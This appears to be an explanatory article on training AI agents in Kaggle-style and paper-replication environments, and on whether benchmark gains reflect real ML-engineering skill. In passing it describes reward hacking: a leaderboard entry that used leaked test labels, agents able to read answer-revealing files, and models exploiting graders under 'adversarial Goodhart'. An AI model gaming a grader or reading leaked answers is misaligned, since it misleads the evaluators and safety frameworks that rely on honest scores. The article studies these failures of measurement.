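# Training AI on benchmark-like environments and the acquisition of general machine learning engineering skill

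## What are these training environments, and which tests do they resemble?

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workspace in which an AI model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. A training program then adjusts the model so that it scores higher. Developers train large language models in many kinds of environments, from mathematics to office work. Some cover machine learning engineering (ML engineering), the practical work of preparing data and building, training, testing and running machine learning models.

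The same developers also test their models on ML engineering, partly because a model that does this work well could speed up AI research. Two of the best-known tests are *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025). Researchers at OpenAI introduced both and proposed them as measures for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some of the training environments closely resemble these tests. A model that scores higher after training in them may have become better at engineering in general or only at the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

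### The training loop

RL comes after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. It is now a routine stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes RL as how the company's reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

A round of training starts with a task, which is usually a written prompt and some files. The model works on the task through a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, prompts and a working loop. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it inside a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system. The harness then returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. This can go on for hours. When the model submits something or time runs out, a grader, which may be a short program or another language model,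 scores the attempt. The training program converts the score into a reward, a single number, and changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more likely.

This training doesn't require showing the model a correct solution. It strengthens whatever behavior raised the reward, whether that was a more reliable way of checking results or a trick that the grader happens to score highly.

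A reward means little without something to compare it with, since 0.6 might be superb on one task and feeble on another. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, drops that network. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt competes with its siblings. The training program computes an "advantage" for each one:

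advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for each attempt's advantage when the grader is pass/fail. If one of four attempts at a task passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing attempt more probable and the text of the other three less probable. If three attempts passed and one failed, each success would get about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so environment builders need tasks that the current model sometimes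 solves.

The full method also limits how far one update can shift the probability of any piece of text, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the grader scores only the outcome, every token (word fragment) in an attempt gets the same advantage. The wasted hours of a good twelve-hour engineering run therefore get as much credit as the decisive ones.

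Some developers have moved away from GRPO for this reason. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for ML engineering by splitting each run into windows that end whenever an experiment returns a result, and rewarding each window separately. A crash caused by the model scores −1.0, a valid entry that would win no medal in the original human competition scores −0.4, a bronze or silver scores 1.0, and a gold scores 2.0. An entry gains 0.2 if it improves on the previous one and loses 0.2 if it falls short of it. These rewards are used directly, without comparing attempts in a group. The medals come from Kaggle, as does much of the material used in this field.

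### A Kaggle-style task, from prompt to medal

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The organiser of each competition publishes a dataset and a metric, withholds some of the answers, and ranks entrants by how well they predict the withheld answers. MLE-bench turns 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents, which are models that act through a harness.

In one of the 75 Kaggle competitions, entrants distinguish ships from icebergs in satellite radar images. The agent receives the data and the competition's description, copied from the website. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private even after a competition closes, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new hidden test set from a tenth of the public training data. The agent has 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor. It explores the images, writes code, trains classifiers, compares them on data it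 has set aside, and writes a spreadsheet file with a probability for every test image. It can use a local server to check the file's format, but the server doesn't reveal the score.

The grader then compares the file with the hidden answers. The metric is log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily, and lower scores are better. An entry that gives every image a 50% probability scores 0.693, and a perfect entry scores 0. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), 3,330 teams entered the original competition, and a gold medal required a score of 0.11374, which was 16th place. MLE-bench applies Kaggle's own rules for large competitions, which give bronze to the top 10% of teams, silver to the top 5%, and gold to roughly the top ten plus 0.2%. The headline figure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned a medal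 of any colour.

The agent must make its predictions with a model it has trained or built, and it may not type in answers from memory or look up solutions online. Chan and colleagues also used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each competition.

When MLE-bench launched in October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 16.9% of competitions, or 34.1% when it could keep the best of eight attempts. It is debatable how much of such a score is due to the model rather than the harness. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose harness OpenHands and 0.8% with another harness, MLAB.

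Two years later, the figures are far higher. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It reached 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0% within 48, from a single run at each length. Another system, AIBuildAI-2, had already reached 70.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. None of the systems in the paper's comparison runs on GPT-6 Astra, so the best score now possible may well be higher. The official leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository includes a 77.78% entry from February 2026, but OpenAI marks it as having used leaked test labels. In at least four of the 75 competitions, files that the agent can read reveal the answers. Chen and colleagues left entries that used feedback from the test set out of their comparison.

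Many groups run only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions, for which an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours. Du and colleagues ran several models on it in the same harness, which allows a cleaner comparison of the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions, just one medal more than GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, which each won medals in 72.7%.

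Medals are also an odd way to measure performance. On one Lite task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams had perfect scores. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that an entry scoring 0.99996 out of 1 therefore wins no medal. Today's agents also have tools that the original entrants lacked, so a medal in an old competition is somewhat less of an achievement now than it was then.

### A paper-replication task, from prompt to score

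In PaperBench, an agent receives a published machine learning paper and must write code that reproduces the paper's experiments from scratch. The benchmark has no existing leaderboard to use. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning had highlighted in 2024.

One of them, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after someone corrects its other errors. The agent receives the paper and a page or so of clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not open the authors' code, and it doesn't see the grading scheme. In the original experiments it had up to 12 hours. It must hand in a repository with a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, to prevent the agent from passing off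 numbers it typed in as results.

Grading follows a rubric, a tree of requirements that Starace and colleagues wrote with one of each paper's authors. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This is divided into narrower requirements until each one, called a leaf, is something a grader can pass or fail. There are 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers. For the paper on forgetting, one leaf requires that the code generate a certain model's predictions on a certain dataset. Another requires that the script actually ran the evaluation of one forecasting method on every configuration. A third requires that the results match the paper's finding that removing a particular term from the method lowers its average accuracy score. Each requirement above the leaves is scored as the weighted average of those directly below it, up to the top. If those three leaves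 made up one branch with equal weights, an agent that wrote and ran the code but got the wrong result would receive two thirds of that branch's credit.

A language model grades the submissions because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade each one. The model's grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 accounts for both false passes and false failures, and a perfect score is 1.

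The launch scores from April 2025 are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the main experiment with 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% in a harness that stopped it from quitting early. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1.

For RL, Kaggle entries are much cheaper to grade than paper replications. Grading a Kaggle entry takes a few lines of code. At 2025 prices, the PaperBench judge cost about $66 per submission, so grading a GRPO group of four attempts would have cost about $264, on top of about $400 for each attempt by o1. PaperBench also has a lighter version, at about $10 a paper, in which the judge reads the code but the code isn't run. Training on it would therefore reward code that looks right, and scores on it correlated only weakly with scores on the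 full test.

### RE-Bench and MLGym

RE-Bench, another test that recurs in this literature, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended research engineering problems. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues built it in 2024. Starace and colleagues describe its tasks as more self-contained than those in their own test, PaperBench, and note that on most of them the agent can call a scoring function for an exact measure of its performance. MLE-bench has no such function, so agents must estimate how well they are doing. In RE-Bench's launch results, agents were ahead of the humans early on but fell behind when both had more time, and o1 showed the same pattern on PaperBench.

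MLGym is a set of 13 smaller tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses MLGym to test research agents, lists house-price prediction, image classification and captioning, language modelling, video-game control, and strategy games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each task has a baseline solution to beat and its own grader, which returns one number. A summary score combines the tasks by measuring how often a model comes within a given factor of the best model's result, over a range of factors.

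PostTrainBench is more informative about the newest models here than either of those tests. An agent gets ten hours to train a raw language model to do well on a target such as mathematics or medical dialogue. In the results that Chen and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the agents with an average of 41.8. The developers' own tuned versions of the same raw models averaged 51.1. So the best agent was still some way behind professional teams on this kind of work, though those teams had no ten-hour limit.

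### One workspace for testing and for training

Developers can use the same container, metric and grader for testing or training. Together these produce a score, which a developer can report or use to update the model's weights.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) provides environments for both training and evaluation. It packages more than 200 Kaggle competitions in a format modeled on MLE-bench's. Each competition has a description, a dataset with a hidden part, a grader and a copy of the human leaderboard. 150 competitions are for training and 50 are for evaluation. The agent has the same five basic actions in both, such as requesting the task description, testing code, or running a solution to get a score.

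The reward is based on leaderboard position rather than medals. An entry that would rank at place *p* among *N* entries scores 1 − *p*/*N*, averaged over Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. This choice matters for a method like GRPO. Suppose four attempts at the iceberg task would score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55. None is close to a medal, so if only medals were rewarded, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With the leaderboard reward, their advantages are about −1.18, −0.39, 0 and +1.57, and training can push the model towards whatever the fourth attempt did differently.

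Qiang and colleagues also took 68 of the system's competitions from MLE-bench itself. The evaluation set contains only 50 competitions, so at least 18 from MLE-bench must be in the training set. If a developer trained a model on the full training set and then reported its MLE-bench score, that score would partly reflect tasks the model had already practised.

### Contamination and training on the test task

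Contamination, in the narrow sense, is the presence of a test's own questions, answers or solutions in a model's training. Chan and colleagues borrow a broader definition, "artificially inflated and non-generalizing benchmark performance", which describes the effect. The narrow definition is easier to apply because a developer can check the training data for test material without first having to interpret a score.

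Models may have already seen solutions to Kaggle competitions, because winners post them and models train on much of the public web. Chan and colleagues tested whether this affected GPT-4o's results. They measured the underlying model's familiarity with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts by the probability it gave to their exact wording, and found no correlation with GPT-4o's results. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and the medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is decent evidence that familiarity didn't raise GPT-4o's scores, but they note that it doesn't carry over to later models, and an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce rows from one well-known Kaggle dataset.

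Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of task a test uses, but not on the test's own items. Du and colleagues did this openly. They turned past Kaggle competitions into training tasks, added tasks from MLE-Dojo, removed everything that overlapped with MLE-bench, and based the reward on medal thresholds. These training tasks are clean by the narrow definition, but they have the same format as MLE-bench: a Kaggle description, a fixed dataset, a fixed metric, a hidden test set and medals. Whether this is fair preparation is debatable. Neither of the checks on GPT-4o would have detected it, because a model can be unfamiliar with a competition and still be practiced in the format.

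## When does practising for a test count as learning the skill?

Schools faced this question long before AI developers did. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing in the United States, warned that wide use of a test would weaken the link between its scores and the abilities behind them, because teachers would start to treat the tested behaviour as the goal. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, quotes the warning in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) and notes that very little depended on test scores in 1951. He has developed a framework for distinguishing preparation that raises skill from preparation that only raises scores.

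### How preparation inflates scores

A test samples a small part of a large subject. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) uses vocabulary as an example. A typical adolescent knows thousands of words, but testing 40 carefully chosen ones is enough to compare students' vocabularies fairly well. If a teacher drills students on those 40 words, they may all get full marks, and their scores will be almost useless for estimating how many of the other words they know.

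Koretz's framework classifies how teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. They may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, which usually raises real achievement. They may also cheat. Reallocation and coaching are harder to judge.

Reallocation shifts effort to the parts of a subject that the test emphasises. This can help if those parts matter most, but it inflates scores if students lose ground on important material that the test leaves out. Coaching focuses on narrow, often incidental features of the test, such as question formats and scoring rules. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test suggested memorising the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras' theorem, such as 3:4:5. A student could then answer some questions correctly without knowing how to use the theorem.

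Koretz treats a test and the skill it should measure as two differently weighted mixtures of elements. Suppose ML engineering consisted only of building models and cleaning data, which mattered equally, but a test gave 90% of its weight to building models. If training raised an agent's model-building by 20 points and lowered its data cleaning by 10, its test score would rise by 17 points (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10), while its overall skill would rise by 5 (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10). This is reallocation, and the agent really has become better at building models. Coaching would distort the model-building score itself. For example, an agent might learn that row numbers in Kaggle datasets sometimes reveal the answers, and score higher without building better models.

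Choosing a more relevant test doesn't prevent score inflation. In Education Week (2008), Koretz pointed out that some of the most serious known cases came from Kentucky, whose test followed the state's own teaching standards. Inflation depends on predictability, because teachers can prepare students narrowly for the next test only if they know something about its content, format, style or scoring. This makes MLE-bench very vulnerable, since its 75 competitions are public and every agent faces the same ones.

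### Checking a gain with an audit test

If students have become better readers, they should do better on other reading tests too. Researchers therefore compare gains on the test whose scores teachers are under pressure to raise with gains on an audit test, which covers similar skills but which teachers have little reason to prepare students for.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made this comparison after Texas reported very large gains on its state test. Students had to pass the test to graduate, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. The questions changed each year, but each version was much like the last. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no stakes for schools. Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put the two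 tests on a common scale.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. Reading scores also rose in the rest of the country, and only white students in Texas improved more than their counterparts nationally, by just 0.08. In mathematics, Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national trend, so some of their improvement was probably real, though their gains on the state test were larger still.

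The cause of the gap is less certain. Klein and colleagues considered narrow test preparation a plausible explanation but had no direct evidence for it, and the two tests may have covered somewhat different material. Researchers have also long disagreed about what causes score inflation in general. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* accuses Koretz and his colleagues of misrepresenting a well-known 1980s study by John Cannell, who mainly blamed cheating and lax security. An audit test can't settle this dispute, because leaked answers and coaching both raise scores on one test but not the other. Both can also happen with AI benchmarks, and the MLE-bench leaderboard entry that used leaked test labels is an example of leaked answers.

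### Construct validity

A construct is a quality that a test should measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or skill at ML engineering. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating the test score as a measure of that quality. A test may cover too little of the construct, which makes reallocation possible, or its scores may depend on things unrelated to the construct, which makes coaching possible.

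How valid a score is depends on the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a 70% medal rate on MLE-bench is strong evidence that an agent can do well in old Kaggle competitions, but much weaker evidence that it could speed up AI research, which is the conclusion that matters for the developers' safety frameworks.

A test's validity can also change once people start training for it. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, follow Koretz in arguing that evidence that a test is valid when stakes are low isn't enough to justify using it for accountability. The same caution seems right for AI. Even if MLE-bench scores had tracked engineering skill closely among the models of 2024, that would be weak evidence that they do so for models that have since practised on hundreds of similar tasks.

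### Four ways for a score and a skill to come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide these collapses into four forms. They use "goal" for what someone wants and "proxy" for what that person measures. Here the goal is engineering skill and the proxy is a benchmark score.

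Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest score also selects for good luck. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best MLE-bench score. If skill and luck vary equally among the versions, and both follow bell curves, about half of the winner's lead over the average will be luck. This happens even if none of the versions has practised for the test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can estimate the luck and discount it. Running the winner again on new tasks also helps separate skill from luck.

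In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among typical Kaggle entrants, a better rank probably goes with better engineering. Near the top, entrants may combine dozens of models to improve their score in the fourth decimal place, and few companies would want to run the result. In MLE-bench's cactus-spotting task, even a near-perfect entry can miss a medal. Rewarding a model for medals therefore pushes it towards tiny score gains that have little practical value.

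Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they contain more information. Training that rewards length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful engineers tend to write tidy, well-documented code. If the language model that grades paper replications gives higher scores to tidy code, training can make a model's code tidier without making its experiments more careful.

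Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Students then improve on two different tests at once, and the remaining correlation between the tests is likely to fall. If an audit uses a second test with the same format as the first, coaching will raise scores on both, and the gains will look like real learning.

The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. In RL, the model is the other agent, and reward takes the place of the money. On MLE-bench, a model could get reward by reading the answers in the few competitions whose files reveal them. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* didn't cover this form because the models of 2022 were too weak for such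 strategies, but an agent with a command line and 24 hours has far more opportunity to use them.

### Giving every model the same practice

Language models allow a cleaner experiment than schools do, because a researcher can give every model the same extra training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that training on the test task "is not a malpractice" and is probably impossible to prevent, but that it confounds comparisons, since one model may beat another only because it has had more practice.

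Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't gone through the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. The two tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around that time developers began to report putting question-and-answer material into the first stage of training.

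Newer models may simply have used more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

*C* is the computing power used in the first stage of training, *c* is the amount at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

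They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, which left the two groups about half a point apart on each test, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

A second experiment supports the researchers' explanation. They gave some older models a single round of the practice. These models then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice, much like the real leads of the newer models. Giving both groups more practice removed these leads too.

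After equal practice, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved 21. Progress since November 2023, measured by accuracy for a given amount of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

These results don't show whether the practice taught the models mathematics or only how to do GSM8K. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have learned some mathematics. The evidence on MMLU is more specific. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models the same MMLU questions without listing the possible answers, then checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had almost no lead in this format but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the questions were made multiple-choice. So the newer models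 seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

These models are all old and small by current standards, and their practice consisted of short questions with known answers rather than RL on long tasks. The findings are good evidence that unequal practice can produce a large and misleading lead, but they don't show how much of the current leads on MLE-bench comes from practice.

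Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, later tested whether different benchmarks would rank models more similarly if every model had equal practice. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the benchmark's training questions and then ranked them on its test questions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

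This method ranks models by their potential, meaning how well they do after practice. That is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a new job, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary score is still needed to know what a model can do today.

Equal practice would take much more machine time for agents that work on a task all day. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each of the 1,464 fine-tuned models they kept, which meant about 4,400 training runs, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the questions were short. Suppose instead that each model practised on the 150 Kaggle-style training competitions in MLE-Dojo, with four attempts at each, and that each attempt took the 24 hours MLE-bench allows. One pass through the set would take 14,400 machine-hours per model. Ten passes would take 144,000, or more than 16 years on a single machine,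 not counting the computation needed to run and update the model itself.

Paper replication would cost more. At 2025 prices for o1, one attempt and its grading cost about $466, so a single pass of four attempts at each of 100 papers would cost about $186,000 per model. These are rough estimates, and shorter time limits and falling prices could reduce them a lot. Evaluators could also avoid most of the repeated attempts by fine-tuning every model on the same recordings of successful runs. But they could fine-tune a model with private weights only if its developer offered a way to do it. Giving all the agents the same written guide and worked examples before the test would be a cheap partial substitute.

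### How close was the practice?

Practice material varies widely in how closely it resembles a test. The table orders the possibilities from most to least similar, using the iceberg competition from MLE-bench as the test.

| Practice material | Example | What could raise the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The iceberg competition with its answers | Memory of the answers |
| Same items, reworded | The same images and answers with a new description and new file names | Memory of the images or of a winning solution |
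| Same generator | Other past competitions from Kaggle's archive | Skill, plus familiarity with how Kaggle competitions work |
| Same format | A company's private dataset with a fixed metric, a hidden test set and medals | Skill, plus familiarity with the contest routine |
| Same trade | Repairing a failed training run or building a data pipeline | Mostly skill |

A generator is the process that produced the test's items, such as a program that writes new problems or, as here, an archive from which someone picked them. The first two kinds of practice are contamination in the narrow sense. They include training on the MLE-bench competitions in MLE-Dojo. Du and colleagues avoided those competitions, but their tasks came largely from Kaggle, so the tasks shared the test's generator as well as its format. The practice questions for MMLU came from other benchmarks and shared only that test's format.

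The amount and variety of practice matter, as well as how closely it resembles the test. Thousands of varied competitions in the test's format could teach more engineering than ten narrow tasks from a real job. But the more closely the practice resembles the test, the weaker a higher score is as evidence of greater skill, because the gain has more possible explanations.

### The transfer ratio

A simple number helps to compare these cases. The transfer ratio is the gain on a fresh test divided by the gain on the test that the training resembled:

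transfer ratio = gain on the fresh test ÷ gain on the trained test

Suppose training raises a model's medal rate on MLE-bench by 20 percentage points and its success rate on new engineering tasks by 5. If the two tests are equally hard and the new tasks represent the skill well, about a quarter of the gain carried over. The model has become somewhat better at engineering, but much less than its MLE-bench gain suggests.

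Ceilings can make the ratio misleading. Suppose the 20-point gain was from 60% to 80%, and the 5-point gain was from 92% to 97%. The model halved its failures on the trained test and more than halved them on the fresh one, yet the ratio is still 0.25. A ceiling on the trained test instead makes transfer look better than it was, because it shrinks the gain that the ratio divides by. Klein and colleagues suspected that some Texas students had reached the top of the state test. If so, the real gap between the two tests was even larger than it looked.

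Comparing gains on two tests can also mislead when one test is harder. An improvement that triples a model's odds of success on every task would raise its score from 50% to 75% on one test, but from 5% to about 13.6% on a much harder one. The ratio of the second gain to the first is about 0.35, even though the improvement carried over completely. Before interpreting such a ratio, an evaluator therefore needs to know how the two scores normally move together in models that haven't had the practice.

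Scores on small tests are noisy. MLE-bench Lite has only 22 competitions, so a gain of 5 points is about one extra medal. If a model had a 50% chance of a medal in each competition, its score on a single run would have a standard error of about 11 points. The ratio of two such numbers can take almost any value.

Scores may also rise for reasons unrelated to the practice, so the calculation needs a control, which is a copy of the original model that skips the practice but gets the same harness, time limit and number of attempts. If an improved harness raises the control's score by 4 points on both tests, the practice itself added only 16 points and 1 point, and the ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. A second copy, given the same amount of RL on unrelated tasks, would show whether any extra training would have raised the scores as much.

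Controlling for the national trend changes the Texas result considerably. White fourth graders in Texas gained 0.13 standard deviations on the national reading test and 0.31 on the state test, a ratio of about 0.42. Their gain on the national test was 0.08 larger than the country's, and using that difference instead of the full gain lowers the ratio to about 0.26. The state-test gain can't be corrected in the same way because students in other states didn't take the Texas test.

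The result can depend heavily on the choice of fresh test. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU. Their lead was larger on ARC, which has different questions in the same multiple-choice format, and almost disappeared on MMLU questions without the answer choices. If those leads came from practice, the transfer ratio would be above 1 on ARC and about 0.12 on MMLU without the choices. A ratio therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how the fresh test differs from the practice.

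### Is this just ordinary education?

People learn trades by practising them, and human data scientists practise on Kaggle competitions. A 2011 defence of teaching to the test in The Wilson Quarterly describes it as what teachers are "legally and ethically obligated to do", as long as they focus on the subject rather than on test-taking techniques. By this argument, a model that trains on hundreds of varied competitions is learning the skill, because it has to clean data, choose methods, notice mistakes and check results, and there may be no trick that works across all of them.

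Practice can also make a score more accurate. Koretz allows that coaching may help if an unfamiliar format would otherwise make people look less skilled than they are. Agents seem to face the same risk, since GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench differed more than tenfold between harnesses. Some training in how to use the tools and submit a valid file could reveal skill the agent already had.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

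But an Olympic race is a goal in itself. Whoever runs fastest in Mexico City deserves the medal, even if they would lose at sea level. An AI agent's medal in a Kaggle competition that closed years ago matters only as evidence of how well the agent would do other work, and practising for such medals can weaken that evidence.

The amount of practice also makes the comparison with students less reassuring. A student who sits a few past papers must still rely mostly on general ability, whereas a developer can give a model hundreds of thousands of practice problems and reinforce whatever raises the score. Giving every model the same practice makes the ranking fairer, but all the scores may still be too high. That matters a great deal for a safety framework, which has to judge whether a model can do dangerous or important work at all, regardless of how it ranks.

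Developers have good reason to teach models ML engineering, and Kaggle-style tasks are a sensible part of that training. But the case for practice is much less convincing as a defence of the resulting score. A developer that trains on such tasks and then reports a higher MLE-bench result as evidence of general engineering skill needs to show gains on work the model hasn't practised.

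## Does training on Kaggle-style tasks help on unseen competitions?

The most direct test is to train a model on some competitions and evaluate it on others. Several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small open-weight models. Training usually improves the models' results on the unseen competitions. But many of the gains amount to a few medals, and some come from submitting valid files more often rather than from building better predictors.

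### Twelve specialists

Some striking results on MLE-bench come from models trained and tested on the same competitions, so they aren't evidence about unseen ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model, on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. Each run took one to three days on eight GPUs. The reward for a working program was its score from MLE-bench's grader, so each copy was trained using the same hidden answers that were later used to evaluate it.

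For the final result, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang took the best of 128 programs according to the same grader. The larger models in the comparison, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE harness, had to pick their best program without access to the hidden answers. The small specialist models were 22% ahead of Claude on average. The researchers count the small model as the best on 8 of the 12 competitions, but it ranks first on only 7 according to the scores in their table.

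The researchers also had to correct a bias towards quick programs. The training system updated the model as results arrived, so a one-minute program could supply ten updates for every one from a ten-minute program. In a text-classification competition about requests for free pizza, the model settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored better. Multiplying each update by the program's running time reduced the bias, but programs still tended to get faster during training.

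The experiment shows that RL can make a very small model good at one competition, which may be enough for someone with only one problem to solve. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang leave generalisation to new tasks for future work.

### Nine practice tasks and ten new ones

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on nine quick tasks, such as spotting cacti in aerial photographs, and evaluated it on ten other MLE-bench competitions. The model first learned to imitate 10,000 runs by a GPT-4o-mini agent. They then used RL to train it on single steps from those runs. The model proposed one change to a working script, and the environment ran the new version. The reward was the improvement in score as a fraction of the gap between the starting script and the best human result, or −1 for an error.

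On the ten new competitions, the trained model improved the starting scripts by an average of 15.9%, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model. On three of the practised tasks, the figures were 18.0% and 1.0%. The trained model's lead on the new competitions was therefore about 84% of its lead on those three practised tasks, which looks like almost complete transfer.

Two competitions account for 79% of the total improvement on the new tasks. The improvement was 73% on identifying whales and 52% on cleaning up scanned documents, while the median was under 2%. Without those two competitions, the ratio falls to about 0.24, which shows how heavily the average depends on them, though dropping the two best results isn't a fair way to estimate the true ratio. These percentages also depend on how poor each starting script was.

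The direction of the results is better evidence, because the trained model beat the untrained one on all ten new competitions. If training had made no difference, one model would beat the other on all ten only about once in 500 times. Still, several margins are tiny. A plain-language summary of *ML-Agent* describes a model that "performs well on many new tasks", which seems generous, since it improved the script by less than 2% on six of the ten.

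The imitation stage was essential for improvement on new tasks. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and applied RL to the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's scripts improved by 13% on the practised tasks but became 12% worse on the new ones. More varied practice also helped. RL on three, six and nine tasks improved results on the new competitions by about 3%, 6% and 16%.

### Larger training sets

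In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo, after removing 68 that overlap with MLE-bench. They too trained on single steps, because whole runs take hours. Every program the model wrote became the starting point for a new exercise, which was to debug the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked.

This soon produces more starting points than anyone can afford to run, so the training system favours those with high "learnability potential":

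potential = standard deviation of the rewards × (1 − mean reward)

Suppose four attempts from one starting point earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.3 and the mean is 0.4, so the potential is 0.18. If all four earn the same reward, the potential is zero.

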